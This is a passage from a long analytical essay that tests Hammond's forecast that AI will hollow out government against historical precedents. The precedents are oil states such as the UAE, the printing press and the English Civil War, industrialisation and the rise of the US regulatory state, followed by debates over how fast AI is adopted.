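Hammond is more positive about one of them, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which he discussed in an interview with Forethought as a preview of government after scarcity. When the interviewer suggested that conditions must be very different for guest workers, Hammond replied that the UAE was better than some of its neighbours and very westernised. A listener objected that the UAE was a much bleaker model for the future than the interview suggested, because it was probably supporting the Rapid Support Forces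 in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. By some estimates from satellite images, that militia killed about 60,000 residents of El Fasher. Hammond's third *AI and Leviathan* essay is also less favourable than the interview. It groups Gulf-style monarchies with Chinese-style police states, and contrasts both with open societies that have modernised their governments.

The guest workers also complicate the theory in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The UAE has about nine foreign workers for each local one, according to a 2019 commentary reposted by The Living Library. The country depends heavily on these foreign workers, who cannot vote and can be sent home, yet it gives generous benefits to citizens, whose work it needs much less. So a state can rely on people's work without giving them rights, and it can treat its citizens well even when it doesn't need their work. But Emirati citizens could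 do little to keep their benefits if their rulers decided to withdraw them.

Norway shows that resource wealth does not have to produce an unaccountable government. It was a democracy before it found oil, and it uses its sovereign wealth fund to pay for public services. Other rich democracies might keep their institutions if AI profits replaced taxes on wages. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. Advanced AI could remove all of those needs at once.

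### A poor state or an unaccountable one

If AI becomes as capable as Hammond expects, the evidence suggests that the United States government is more likely to become unaccountable than poor. AI that replaces most workers would probably make the economy much larger, and Congress could change what it taxes. Collecting most revenue from a few large companies might be easier than auditing millions of households, although those companies would have the money and influence to resist.

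The government could still run short of money during the transition. Workers could lose their jobs before growth makes up the lost revenue, and the government would have to support them while paying interest on its debt. That interest came to $1.36 trillion in fiscal 2026, about a quarter of its revenue. Hammond also expects nursing, teaching and policing to become much more expensive relative to machine-made goods. The risk is greater for countries without large AI companies. If a firm there replaces its staff with an American AI service, the country's government loses the taxes on their wages, while much of the profit goes to the United States.

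The argument that AI could make states unaccountable to their citizens rests mainly on theory and on an imperfect comparison with oil states, since no government has yet been able to do without its people. A state could become unaccountable without the economy stalling or the tax system failing, and the growth that would solve the state's budget problems could make this outcome more likely.

The two outcomes would make different things obsolete. In Hammond's scenario, the government can no longer pay for or carry out many of its functions, and private organisations take them over. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the tax office may work better than ever and the state may become more powerful, while elections and public schools lose much of their practical value to those in charge. That loss would not show up as court backlogs or budget shortfalls.

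## The comparison with the printing press

In the third *AI and Leviathan* essay, Hammond starts by assuming that powerful AI in many hands will be at least as destabilising as the printing press. He argues that printing led to civil wars and uprisings and ultimately drove the consolidation of the modern nation-state.

His main example is the English Civil War. Cheap print spread dissent and showed people how differently their neighbours thought. Controls on the press collapsed, religious radicals found allies and organised against the Church of England, and Parliament challenged the king's authority. Fighting began in 1642, and in 1649 the winning side beheaded Charles I.

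### Hammond's dates

The first essay places the invention of printing two centuries before the war, which is about right, since Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. Hammond explains the gap by arguing that the war came just as printing took off. He marks that takeoff with the King James Bible of 1611 and the Oxford Gazette, which he calls the first regularly published English newspaper and places 55 years after the Bible.

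Printing did surge in the early 1640s. Far Outliers (2023), a blog, gives just over 600 surviving titles a year for the 1630s, 848 for 1640 and 2,042 for 1641. Clegg's *The end of censorship* (2009) counts 2,177 for 1641 and 4,188 for 1642, the most in any year before the eighteenth century. These are counts of titles, so they overstate the growth in printing if short pamphlets replaced long books.

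Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but they collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber, a royal court that had enforced them. Parliament restored licensing in June 1643 with its *Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, which required a licence for every book and pamphlet and let officers break down doors to find secret presses. Parliament admitted that its earlier orders had achieved little, because people had set up so many private presses that "no industry could be sufficient" to catch them all. It passed *An Ordinance against unlicensed or scandalous Pamphlets* in 1647 and, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, continued to impose controls until 1695. The licensers of the 1640s were overloaded, as Hammond expects regulators to be, but licensing outlasted the crisis by decades.

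The Oxford Gazette is also a poor marker, because it was the government's own paper and began only in 1665. Gale dates the first new newsbook after the end of Star Chamber to November 1641, and several competitors followed within weeks. The King James Bible was likewise a royal project, and people had been reading printed Bibles in English since the 1520s.

The corrected dates help Hammond in one respect, because they place both the end of press controls and the arrival of political newsbooks before the fighting. But they also show that the political crisis came before the boom in printing. Charles had governed without Parliament for eleven years and recalled it in 1640 because he needed money to fight a rebellion in Scotland. Its members then dismantled his government piece by piece, including Star Chamber, and he lost control of the printers because he was losing power more generally.

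Clegg writes that most historians attribute the surge in titles to the end of censorship, although the bibliographers D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert have challenged this view. In *The printing explosion 1640-1660*, Hill supports the majority view with the case of Joseph Mede, a scholar who wrote about the coming reign of Christ on earth. Mede did not dare publish his speculations under the old censorship, and they appeared only after 1640, at Parliament's insistence. Hill also concedes that the censorship had worked only intermittently.

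Either way, the technology had hardly changed. The price of books in England fell by 75% between 1450 and 1530 and then levelled off, so books had been cheap for a century before the war.

### Effects on growth, religion and government

Economists have tried to measure the effects of printing by comparing cities. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) found that European cities with a press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities. The cities with presses had no significant growth advantage in the century before.

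Printers might have chosen cities that were about to prosper. At first, only a few people in Mainz knew how to cast movable type, and printers spread outwards from there, so a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press early, whatever its prospects. To address the selection problem, Dittmar used only the differences in printing that came from distance to Mainz, and the effect on growth was still large.

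Most of the benefit went to ports, where merchants could use printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. Economists have found no effect of the press in data on overall productivity or income per person. Barnard writes in *The Cambridge History of the Book in Britain* that importers in Britain probably made more profit from paper than printers, booksellers and bookbinders made from all printed texts. Printing could evidently have large political effects while remaining a small part of the economy.

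The effects on religion are larger but harder to measure. In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2012) asked whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to turn Protestant. In a simple comparison, they were slightly less likely to, but printers favoured large cities, which tended to stay Catholic for other reasons. After adjusting for size, location and other differences, Rubin found that a press raised the chance of a city being Protestant in 1600 by 11 percentage points. When he used distance from Mainz, as Dittmar did, the estimated effect was 52.1 points in 1530 and 28.7 points in 1600. In the published version, Rubin (2014), the estimate for 1600 is at least 29 points.

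The estimate varies so much with the method that it should be treated with caution. The method based on Mainz works only if being near Mainz affected a city's religion through printing and nothing else. This condition is hard to satisfy because the Reformation was also largely German and began in Wittenberg, 250 miles from Mainz. Rubin adjusts for each city's distance from Wittenberg and from Zurich, another early centre of reform, which removes the most obvious problem.

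Printing could also plausibly have helped the Reformation. Martin Luther's works sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Reformers' pamphlets usually had about eight pages, so people could hide them easily and read them aloud to neighbours who could not read. But Cologne, a leading centre of German printing, stayed Catholic. Pettegree argues in *Print and the Reformation* that the Reformation in turn revolutionised the market for books. In *Reformation and the Book*, Pettegree and Hall doubt that the German pattern holds for other countries.

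The Reformation in turn strengthened secular rulers. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) describes a bargain in which the Catholic Church endorsed a ruler's authority in exchange for land, tax exemptions and political power. The Church could demand a lot as long as no one else could provide such endorsements. Protestant theologians asked for less, and they also gave rulers legal arguments for seizing monasteries.

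Cantoni and colleagues tracked 3,094 German monasteries. Around towns whose rulers became Protestant, more than two-thirds of the monasteries had closed by 1600. Some of the wealth went to schools and the poor, but rulers enriched themselves significantly in 16 of 18 Protestant territories. In Hesse, former monastery lands provided about a seventh of the state's revenue in 1565. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly chose secular careers, especially in administration, and new construction shifted from churches towards palaces and government offices. Before 1517, the future Protestant and Catholic territories had followed similar trends.

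Together, these studies suggest that printing strengthened German rulers indirectly, by helping a religious movement that let them take over the Church's property. They do not show that printing weakened government. The Church, the rulers' main competitor for land, income and educated staff, lost the most.

### Print, people and war

Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to the press itself. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing transformed intellectual life by producing many identical copies of a text. Scholars in different cities could compare the same tables and maps, correct the errors and build on the result, whereas hand-copied texts tended to get worse with each copy. Eisenstein also thought that print let people quietly support causes that had no advocate in their own parish, which is close to Hammond's point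 about finding allies.

Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were not reliable in this way. Pirates reprinted popular works carelessly, copies of one edition differed, and readers often had good reason to doubt what they bought. Print became trustworthy only after printers, booksellers and authors spent generations working out rules and punishing people who broke them. Parliament said in the 1643 ordinance that even members of the Stationers' Company, the London guild that was supposed to police the trade, were printing books that belonged to their colleagues, partly as revenge on those who had informed against them.

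If Eisenstein is right, a technology that spreads information has some effects of its own, and one might expect AI to have them too. If Johns is right, the effects depend on the guilds, laws and habits that surround the technology, and a forecast based on seventeenth-century England requires similar conditions as well as a similar technology. The city studies give Eisenstein some support, because having a press made a difference between otherwise similar places. But all those places were in Europe and had broadly similar institutions, so the studies cannot show what a press would have done elsewhere.

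A rival account explains the rise of strong states mainly by war. The sociologist Charles Tilly summed it up as "war made the state, and the state made war". Rulers who wanted armies needed money, so they hired officials to count and tax their subjects. The revenue paid for larger armies, and neighbours had to do the same or risk conquest.

Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth developed this idea in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015) to explain why hundreds of weak European states in 1500 had given way to a handful of powerful ones by 1800. In their model, cannon, fortifications and larger armies made war so expensive that money increasingly decided who won. Countries that were already fairly united gained most from building a tax system, while divided ones, where local powers resisted central taxation, fell behind or stopped competing.

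The locations of early presses fit this account better than they fit a simple link between presses and nation-states. By Dittmar's count, 56 Italian cities and 40 German ones had a press by 1500, compared with three in England. Yet Italy and Germany stayed divided until the nineteenth century, while England already had a central government. The Civil War itself increased the English state's power to tax. In July 1643, a month after the printing ordinance, Parliament introduced the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, to pay for its army. The monarchy kept the tax when it returned in 1660.

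Cantoni and colleagues saw no shift towards military construction in Germany before 1600, so preparations for war do not fully explain the rulers' early gains. The two accounts can also be combined, with printing feeding religious conflict and the resulting wars building states. Hammond's version needs something like this, since in it printing leads first to civil war and later to the nation-state. But if war consolidated states, the pattern may not repeat with AI, because a state with nuclear weapons is hard to conquer. A badly run one could survive much longer than a weak German principality could.

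### A delay of 192 years

Gutenberg's press preceded the English Civil War by about 192 years. Some upheaval is almost certain over such a long period. If civil wars occurred at random in a country about once every 50 years, the chance of at least one in 192 years would be about 98%. England also had a civil war before it had printing, since the Wars of the Roses began in 1455, two decades before William Caxton set up the country's first press.

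Hammond can reply that a technology matters when people use it widely, which may be long after its invention. Fourie estimates in *What is an Incunabulum?* that European presses produced about 20 million volumes in their first fifty years and almost 200 million in the next hundred, so average annual output rose about fivefold. But the Reformation began in 1517, only 67 years after Gutenberg, when output was far lower than it was at the start of the Civil War in 1642. If both events count as results of printing, no particular level of output marks the point at which printing became dangerous.

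The delay also means that the history of printing can't be used to predict when AI will disrupt institutions. Hammond expects the courts to be overwhelmed between 2032 and 2035, which is 10 to 13 years after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. After Gutenberg, the Reformation took five to seven times as long to arrive, and the Civil War 15 to 19 times as long. Hammond has reasons to expect a faster transition with AI, but they come from his view of AI, and the history of printing is not evidence for them.

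### Printing without revolution, and revolution without printing

Printing is much older in East Asia than in Europe. Lecture slides from Boston University, *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), date movable type in China to around 1000, and Chinese printers had carved whole pages into wooden blocks for centuries before that. Korean printers were using metal type by 1377, and the Korean court opened its own type foundry in 1403. Printing did not lead to anything like the Reformation in either country. Both governments printed the Confucian classics, which candidates for office had to master, so printing helped train loyal officials.

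The comparison is imperfect. Chinese has thousands of characters, which made movable type less useful than it was for European alphabets, and Korean printing depended heavily on the court. China also had no independent church whose monopoly pamphlets could break. These differences may explain why printing was less disruptive in China and Korea, and they support Johns's view that a technology's effects depend on its surroundings.

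China did suffer a catastrophe at almost the same time as England. The Ming dynasty fell in 1644, after a boom in commercial publishing, so a defender of Hammond's argument might claim this case too. But famine, unpaid soldiers and invasion from Manchuria are more direct explanations. The Ottoman Empire was also in turmoil, even though it had almost no printing in Turkish until the 1720s. Rebels overran much of Anatolia around 1600, and soldiers murdered the sultan in 1622.

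The sociologist Jack Goldstone compared these crises in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) and traced them to population growth. As populations grew, prices rose faster than tax revenue, and too many members of the elite competed for too few positions. Charles I's shortage of money fits this explanation well. Printing could still have worsened the English crisis or given it its religious character.

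### The Catholic Church

The Catholic Church is probably the best historical case of an old institution facing a new information technology. It looked highly exposed because it was rich, unpopular with many believers and slow to change. Cantoni and colleagues point out that it could not easily match the terms Protestants offered to rulers, because a large concession would have meant changing its doctrine, and doing so under pressure would have damaged its credibility. The Council of Trent, which reformed the Church, did not open until 1545, 28 years after Luther's first protest.

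The Church nevertheless survived. In the New Atlantis essay on drones, Sims argues that it came out of the crisis more centralised, more professional and better able to expand around the world. It trained its priests in new seminaries, sent missionaries to Asia and the Americas, and won back parts of Europe, including many Austrian towns that had turned Protestant. It had also used printing from the beginning, and before the Reformation it was one of the printers' best customers, ordering prayer books, papal decrees and the indulgences that Luther attacked.

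The Church survived, but it permanently lost northern Europe, along with a great deal of land and much of its influence over rulers. It continued its core functions, such as worship and the sacraments, wherever it kept its believers. So an institution can lose an enormous amount of power without becoming unnecessary, and it can sometimes survive even if it adapts slowly. But the Church had decades to respond, and an American agency might have only a few years if Hammond is right about the pace of AI.

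### A stronger state

The comparison creates a further difficulty for Hammond. His default path for the United States leads to a much weaker government, but states were stronger after the age of printing than before it. He acknowledges this in the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, where he says that printing and other technologies helped states build armies, collect taxes and form bureaucracies, and that property rights and religious freedom resulted partly from this strengthening.

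He could reconcile the two by treating disorder as the first stage and consolidation as the second. His scenario does end with strong states using AI to conquer their failed neighbours. But without a fixed time between the stages, the theory would be compatible with almost anything, since either a collapsing government or a growing one would confirm it.

The history of printing does support the more limited claim that a technology for spreading information cheaply can help people challenge established authority, even if it barely affects the wider economy. That is a reason to take Hammond's warning seriously, but it does not show which institutions are at risk. Someone in London in 1640 who foresaw that pamphlets would help bring down the old order would still have struggled to guess which institutions would last. Within ten years, Parliament had abolished Star Chamber, the bishops, the House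 of Lords and the monarchy. By 1662, all of them except Star Chamber were back.

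## The comparison with industrialisation

Industrialisation is a closer precedent than printing, because it led to the institutions that Hammond and Ball expect AI to undo. The United States began the nineteenth century with a very small federal government. Railways, factories and a mass electorate outgrew it, and between the 1880s and the 1930s reformers built a much larger regulatory state. According to the analogy, AI will outgrow the regulatory state as industry outgrew the small government before it. In the second *AI and Leviathan* essay, Hammond predicts that the American government of 2040 will look as different to people today as the government of the 1940s would have looked to people before industrialisation.

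Ball told WBUR that America has arguably had several foundings, that people often count the New Deal as one, and that this era seems to be ending. Like Ball, Hammond sees causes older than AI. He says in Statecraft's *How to build state capacity* that Americans have trusted their government less since Nixon's presidency, so each party limits the executive for fear of how the other would use it, and the limits accumulate.

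The modern American state may predate the New Deal. In *Law and the Social Control of American Capitalism*, Novak dates its creation to between 1877 and 1932, before Roosevelt took office. On that dating, the New Deal greatly enlarged a kind of government that already existed.

Hammond expects parts of this history to reverse. His third essay describes a time when distance kept communities apart, schools were local, and people relied on mutual aid for social insurance. Private clubs and associations often supplied what regulation there was. He expects AI to bring back versions of these arrangements, such as neighbourhoods with their own surveillance networks and small education collectives with AI tutors. Whether that is likely depends on why public regulation replaced the older arrangements.

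### Why regulators took over from the courts

*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that Americans turned to regulators because large companies had learned to subvert the courts. Before 1900, people mostly settled major commercial disputes by suing, which worked reasonably well while firms were small. An incomplete survey in 1832 found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000, but by 1917 there were 278 firms with more than $20 million in assets. By 1900, industrial accidents were also killing about 35,000 people and injuring about two million each year.

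A large company could hire better lawyers than its victims, delay a case for years, influence the choice of judges or bribe them. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a firm can defeat any legal action by spending enough on bribes, delay or intimidation, and it will do so whenever the fine would cost more. The size of the fine needed to make a firm behave therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that precautions cost a small workshop $1,000 a year and cut its chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. The law could make it take them in three ways:

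- Under strict liability, the workshop pays for every accident. Precautions reduce its chance of paying by five percentage points, so the fine must be at least $20,000 to make them worthwhile.
- Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it has an accident without having taken precautions. Precautions remove the whole 10% risk of paying, so $10,000 is enough.
- Under regulation, an inspector checks for the precautions themselves. If the inspector catches half of all offenders, a fine of $2,000 is enough.

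Larger firms need proportionately larger fines, but in the model the cost of defeating the law does not rise with the size of the firm. The table assumes this cost is $100,000 for every firm and shows the smallest fine that would work for firms of different sizes.

| Firm | Cost of precautions | Strict liability | Negligence | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | $1,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
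| Mill, 8 times as large | $8,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 |
| Railway, 20 times as large | $20,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| National trust, 80 times as large | $80,000 | $1,600,000 | $800,000 | $160,000 |

All three methods work for the workshop. Strict liability fails for the mill because defeating the law would be cheaper than paying $160,000. Only inspection works for the railway, and none of the three works for the trust.

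Inspection has its own drawback, because inspectors cannot tell which firms' precautions do any good. If precautions cost each workshop $1,000 and prevent $2,500 of expected harm where they are useful, requiring them everywhere is worthwhile only if they are useful in more than 40% of workshops. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that courts would do better than inspection if nobody could corrupt them.

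The model fits the order of events. Congress created a commission to oversee the railways in 1887. In 1906 it gave the commission power over railway rates and passed national laws on food, medicines and meat inspection. Federal regulation of banking followed in 1913. The growth of federal regulation slowed in the 1920s and resumed under Franklin Roosevelt, who brought the securities markets under federal control.

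The model explains the timing less well. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that firms had become large enough to justify regulation years, and possibly decades, before the reforms, so an institution can evidently go on failing for a long time before anyone replaces it. They attribute the delay to politics. By the 1890s, far more voters worked for large companies or shipped goods by rail, and new national magazines could attack industry without depending on local businesses for support.

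### Cheaper lawsuits and cheaper inspections

AI could change several numbers in this model at once. If sensors and software caught every offender instead of half, the fine needed under inspection would fall by half. The fine needed for the trust would then be only $80,000, less than the cost of defeating the law, so regulation would work on a firm that it previously could not control.

Cheaper lawsuits would help the courts too. In the model, every accident leads to a claim, but in practice many victims never sue. If only half did, each payment would have to be twice as large to have the same effect, which would give companies more reason to fight. Smaller payments would be enough if AI helped every victim sue.

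AI could raise or lower the cost of defeating the law. Suppose it gave injured workers lawyers as good as the company's, raising the cost from $100,000 to $500,000. The courts could then control the railway again, even under strict liability. But if AI made it cheap to overwhelm opponents and officials with documents, the cost might fall to $30,000, and the railway would escape the inspectors as well as the courts. So far, people who sue without a lawyer are filing many more cases but still rarely win, so there is little sign that companies find them harder to beat.

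Hammond's prediction that some functions will leave the regulatory agencies fits the first possibility. Shleifer (2010), in *Efficient Regulation*, attributes the spread of regulation around the world to courts' failure to settle disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially, so better courts could conceivably lead to a similar outcome. AI might make courts cheaper and more predictable, but an impartial court also needs judges whom the parties cannot influence. There is some precedent for a retreat in regulation, since the United States has deregulated airlines, trucking and several other industries since the 1970s, and Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that improved courts may be one reason.

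However, Hammond also expects some companies to become as powerful as today's nation-states, and in the model, courts control very large firms least well. His scenario includes multi-billion-dollar companies with three founders and teams of AIs. Having few staff would not make these companies easier to control, because size in the model means a firm's activity and the harm it could do. Companies this large would strengthen the case for inspection, or escape control altogether.

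*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* criticises the model, arguing that people can corrupt regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in every case. Glaeser and Shleifer largely accept this. They note that industries' influence over their own regulators became a major concern after the Second World War, and their published version, Glaeser and Shleifer (2003), also considers using lawsuits and regulation together. This combination seems a plausible result of AI, since records from automated inspections could also help victims prove their cases.

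### Railways and the growth of the federal government

Railways created companies that needed regulation, but they also made it easier for the federal government to supervise its own officials. Early in the nineteenth century, a customs collector in a distant port could take bribes for years before anyone in the capital found out. Presidents and department heads therefore relied on people they trusted personally, and the number of such people was limited. Even in 1850, an inspector needed about 148 hours of non-stop travel to visit every customs office in a typical district and report back. The rail network of 1890 would have roughly halved that time.

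*State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026) tested whether easier supervision helped the US federal government grow. It used digitised lists of federal employees from 1817 to 1905, leaving out the Post Office, the army and the courts, and identified where they worked. The number of employees rose from 917 in 1817 to 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905. Over roughly the same period, the average travel time between Washington and the rest of the country fell by about 70%.

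Railways also bring trade, which gives a government more to tax, so simply comparing places with and without railways would be misleading. Mastrorocco and Teso instead compared counties with similar amounts of local track and similar access to markets, but different changes in travel time to Washington. For example, neither Adams County nor Medina County in Ohio gained any track between 1840 and 1860, and their access to markets improved equally. But track built elsewhere shortened the journey from Medina to Washington more in the 1840s, and the journey from Adams more in the 1850s.

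A substantial fall in travel time to Washington (one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale) made a county about 10 percentage points more likely to have at least one federal employee, an increase of roughly a third over the average. Mastrorocco and Teso estimate that if travel times had stayed at their 1820 level, about 400 fewer counties would have had a federal employee in the early 1900s, a reduction of 24%. Faster travel to New York, Chicago or six other large cities had no such effect, which suggests that the effect came from the connection to the capital.

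The details also suggest that supervision mattered. Faster travel increased the number of managers and clerks, whose work is hard to judge from a distance, but not the number of labourers and other non-clerical staff. It also increased the presence of tax offices, where corruption was a particular risk. Officials in better-connected counties were less likely to share a surname with a colleague, a rough sign that fewer of them got their jobs through family. After the Civil War, these counties also employed a larger share of Southerners, whom Washington had reason to distrust.

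An earlier version, Mastrorocco and Teso (2023), found similar effects for the telegraph between 1845 and 1852, after which every major town had a connection. This evidence is weaker because the telegraph may have reached some places first for reasons that would have brought more federal officials there anyway.

Cheaper monitoring therefore enlarged the American state, but it was only one of several causes. Economic growth also attracted federal offices, and the Civil War marked a turning point in the government's size. The parallel with AI is also imperfect, because the railways helped the government supervise people it still had to employ. If AI both did the clerks' work and checked it, the government could take on more tasks with fewer staff.

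### Whether AI would have the opposite effect

This history is the main objection to Hammond's forecast. Railways and telegraphs made it easier for private parties to coordinate, as he expects AI to do, but the country's government grew. Companies used the new technology to expand nationwide, and their size created a demand for regulators.

Some free-market writers fear a repeat of the political response to industrialisation. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Michael Solon expects political backlashes against AI like those of the late 1800s, but with a much larger federal government to act on them. *Misalignment by design*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another think tank, warns that AI could become the "operating system" of the administrative state.

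Hammond accepts that government grew with the complexity of industrial society, but argues that AI will make private coordination easier to a greater extent than public administration, because the law restrains governments more than companies and companies will adopt AI sooner. He also argues that the growth of government could reverse. If AI can do most intellectual work, people have less need to specialise and trade their skills across a large market, and so less need for common laws to govern it. Later, robots and cheap local energy would let each region make more of its own goods.

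He does not show that this will happen, and the essays do not measure how far AI lowers costs on either side. The legal restraints are also weaker than he suggests, because American agencies can buy much of the data they are not allowed to collect themselves. Faster adoption would give companies an early lead, but railway companies had such a lead for decades before 1887, and the government still used the railways to expand and went on to regulate them.

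The idea of shrinking markets is more original, but it conflicts with the rest of Hammond's scenario, in which a handful of companies pass trillion-dollar valuations and their data centres absorb enormous amounts of capital and energy. Such companies need very large markets to pay for their investment, and customers and suppliers across those markets would still need common rules. Ride-hailing is his best example of private coordination replacing government, but in New York it gave the public regulator more to do.

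His claim could still be right. The railways favoured large organisations, and a technology that favoured small ones might affect government differently. If AI that people could run cheaply at home became nearly as useful as the largest models, small communities could do more for themselves. But his claim would then depend on which kind of AI becomes dominant, and the history of industrialisation cannot settle that.

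### Reform, revolution and what survived

In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, Hammond counts industrialisation among the earlier technological transitions that brought changes of regime. The record varies widely between countries. Britain industrialised first and adapted mostly through reform. Parliament extended the vote in stages from 1832 and created a factory inspectorate in 1833, and the monarchy survived. Germany industrialised rapidly under an emperor, whose government introduced health and accident insurance in the 1880s. The German monarchy fell in 1918, after defeat in war.

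Russia had its revolution in 1917, during a disastrous war, when most Russians were still peasants. In Japan, rebels overthrew the shogun's government in 1868, before the country industrialised, and the new rulers then promoted industry to keep up with the West. Britain industrialised first and had no revolution, which suggests that industrialisation does not cause revolutions by itself. War and the existing government's ability to reform seem to have mattered at least as much.

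The state grew whether or not a country had a revolution. Mastrorocco and Teso cite estimates that the French central government employed about 200,000 people in 1846 and 410,000 in 1886. In those years France went from monarchy to republic to empire and back to republic. In Italy, the number rose from 50,000 in 1861 to nearly 377,000 in 1910 under a single monarchy. The United States kept its constitution, although it fought a civil war.

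Old institutions often survived even when regimes fell. Lemercier's *How do businesspeople like their courts* describes the French commercial courts, where elected business people have judged disputes since the mid-sixteenth century. The courts survived the French Revolution and flourished in the nineteenth century, after Napoleon had codified the law and centralised the administration. They probably lasted partly because their judges knew the trades they dealt with.

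In the United States, Congress, the state legislatures and the common-law courts all survived the change to a regulatory state. The courts resisted it at first, as in 1905, when the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers' working hours. They also lost some of their work when states replaced injured workers' lawsuits against employers with compensation schemes. But they kept most of their other functions, and the new agencies still needed the courts to enforce many agency decisions. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that a company finds it harder to corrupt a court when a powerful agency brings the case than when an injured worker does, so the agencies may have made the courts more effective.

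## Whether AI spreads faster than the state can adapt

Hammond's argument depends on how quickly AI spreads, because a slow government can cope with a new technology if everyone else is slow to adopt it too. Railway companies operated for decades before Congress regulated them, and the federal government still caught up. Suppose companies adopt a technology at a steady rate, and public offices follow the same path three years later. The offices are at most 10 percentage points behind if full adoption takes 30 years, but as much as 60 points behind if it takes five.

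A state can realistically take three years to respond to a new AI technology. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law for AI developers, until September 2025. Other states moved faster once they had an example to copy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #170*, Illinois legislators passed a version that adds outside audits in May 2026.

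### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, even if the technology improves quickly.

Narayanan described how AI spreads in an interview for O'Reilly's *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, and early users work out what the products are good for. Then whole industries, and sometimes the law, adapt, which takes the longest. Early attempts to electrify factories, for example, brought little advantage. The large gains came when manufacturers realised that electricity could power many small, specialised machines around the building instead of relying on one central engine.

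Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution is often justified. For example, one company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

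Courts, benefit offices and drug regulators make many decisions of this kind, so they will probably adopt AI slowly. But hospitals and insurers probably will too, so the gap in adoption between public and private bodies would stay small.

However, people can overload an institution without any organisation adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. The same applies to a tenant who uses a chatbot to sue a landlord. AI could therefore overload public offices within a few years, even if it took decades to change how most organisations work. Replacing those offices with private services would take longer, because companies would have to build the services and persuade people to trust them.

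Narayanan and Kapoor share some of Hammond's pessimism about the federal government. They blame "sclerosis" for its failure to prepare for AI's risks, and point out elsewhere that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Even if AI spreads slowly, institutions might not use the extra time to adapt.

### Fast users inside slow organisations

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon begins to speed up its own development. The reply argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of AI's spread. A hospital may take years to approve a new tool, but its doctors can start using ChatGPT right away. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from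 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor object in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that adoption figures show little about what people use AI for. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% a year earlier. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day.

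The two figures for doctors differ so much that the surveys must have had different questions or different respondents. Neither measured how much AI changed the doctors' decisions.

The AI Futures Project's reply also poses a problem for Hammond, whose argument requires AI to spread quickly while the government lags behind. The project thinks adoption matters most in three groups: the AI companies themselves, the military, and the government, especially politicians and their staff. It expects parts of the government to adopt AI quickly. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most companies to adopt AI slowly.

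Hammond could still be right about courts and regulators. If so, the army and politicians' offices would modernise before the bodies meant to restrain them, which would push the country towards a despotic state rather than a weak one.

### Adoption in government and business

By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, according to Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% by the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected.

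Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most technologies in history. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls this adoption so normal that it is boring. These views conflict less than they seem to, since a technology can reach many people quickly and still change little of what each of them does.

Government use of AI appears to be growing rapidly from a low base. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the generative AI uses reported by 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes. The AI Futures Project cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

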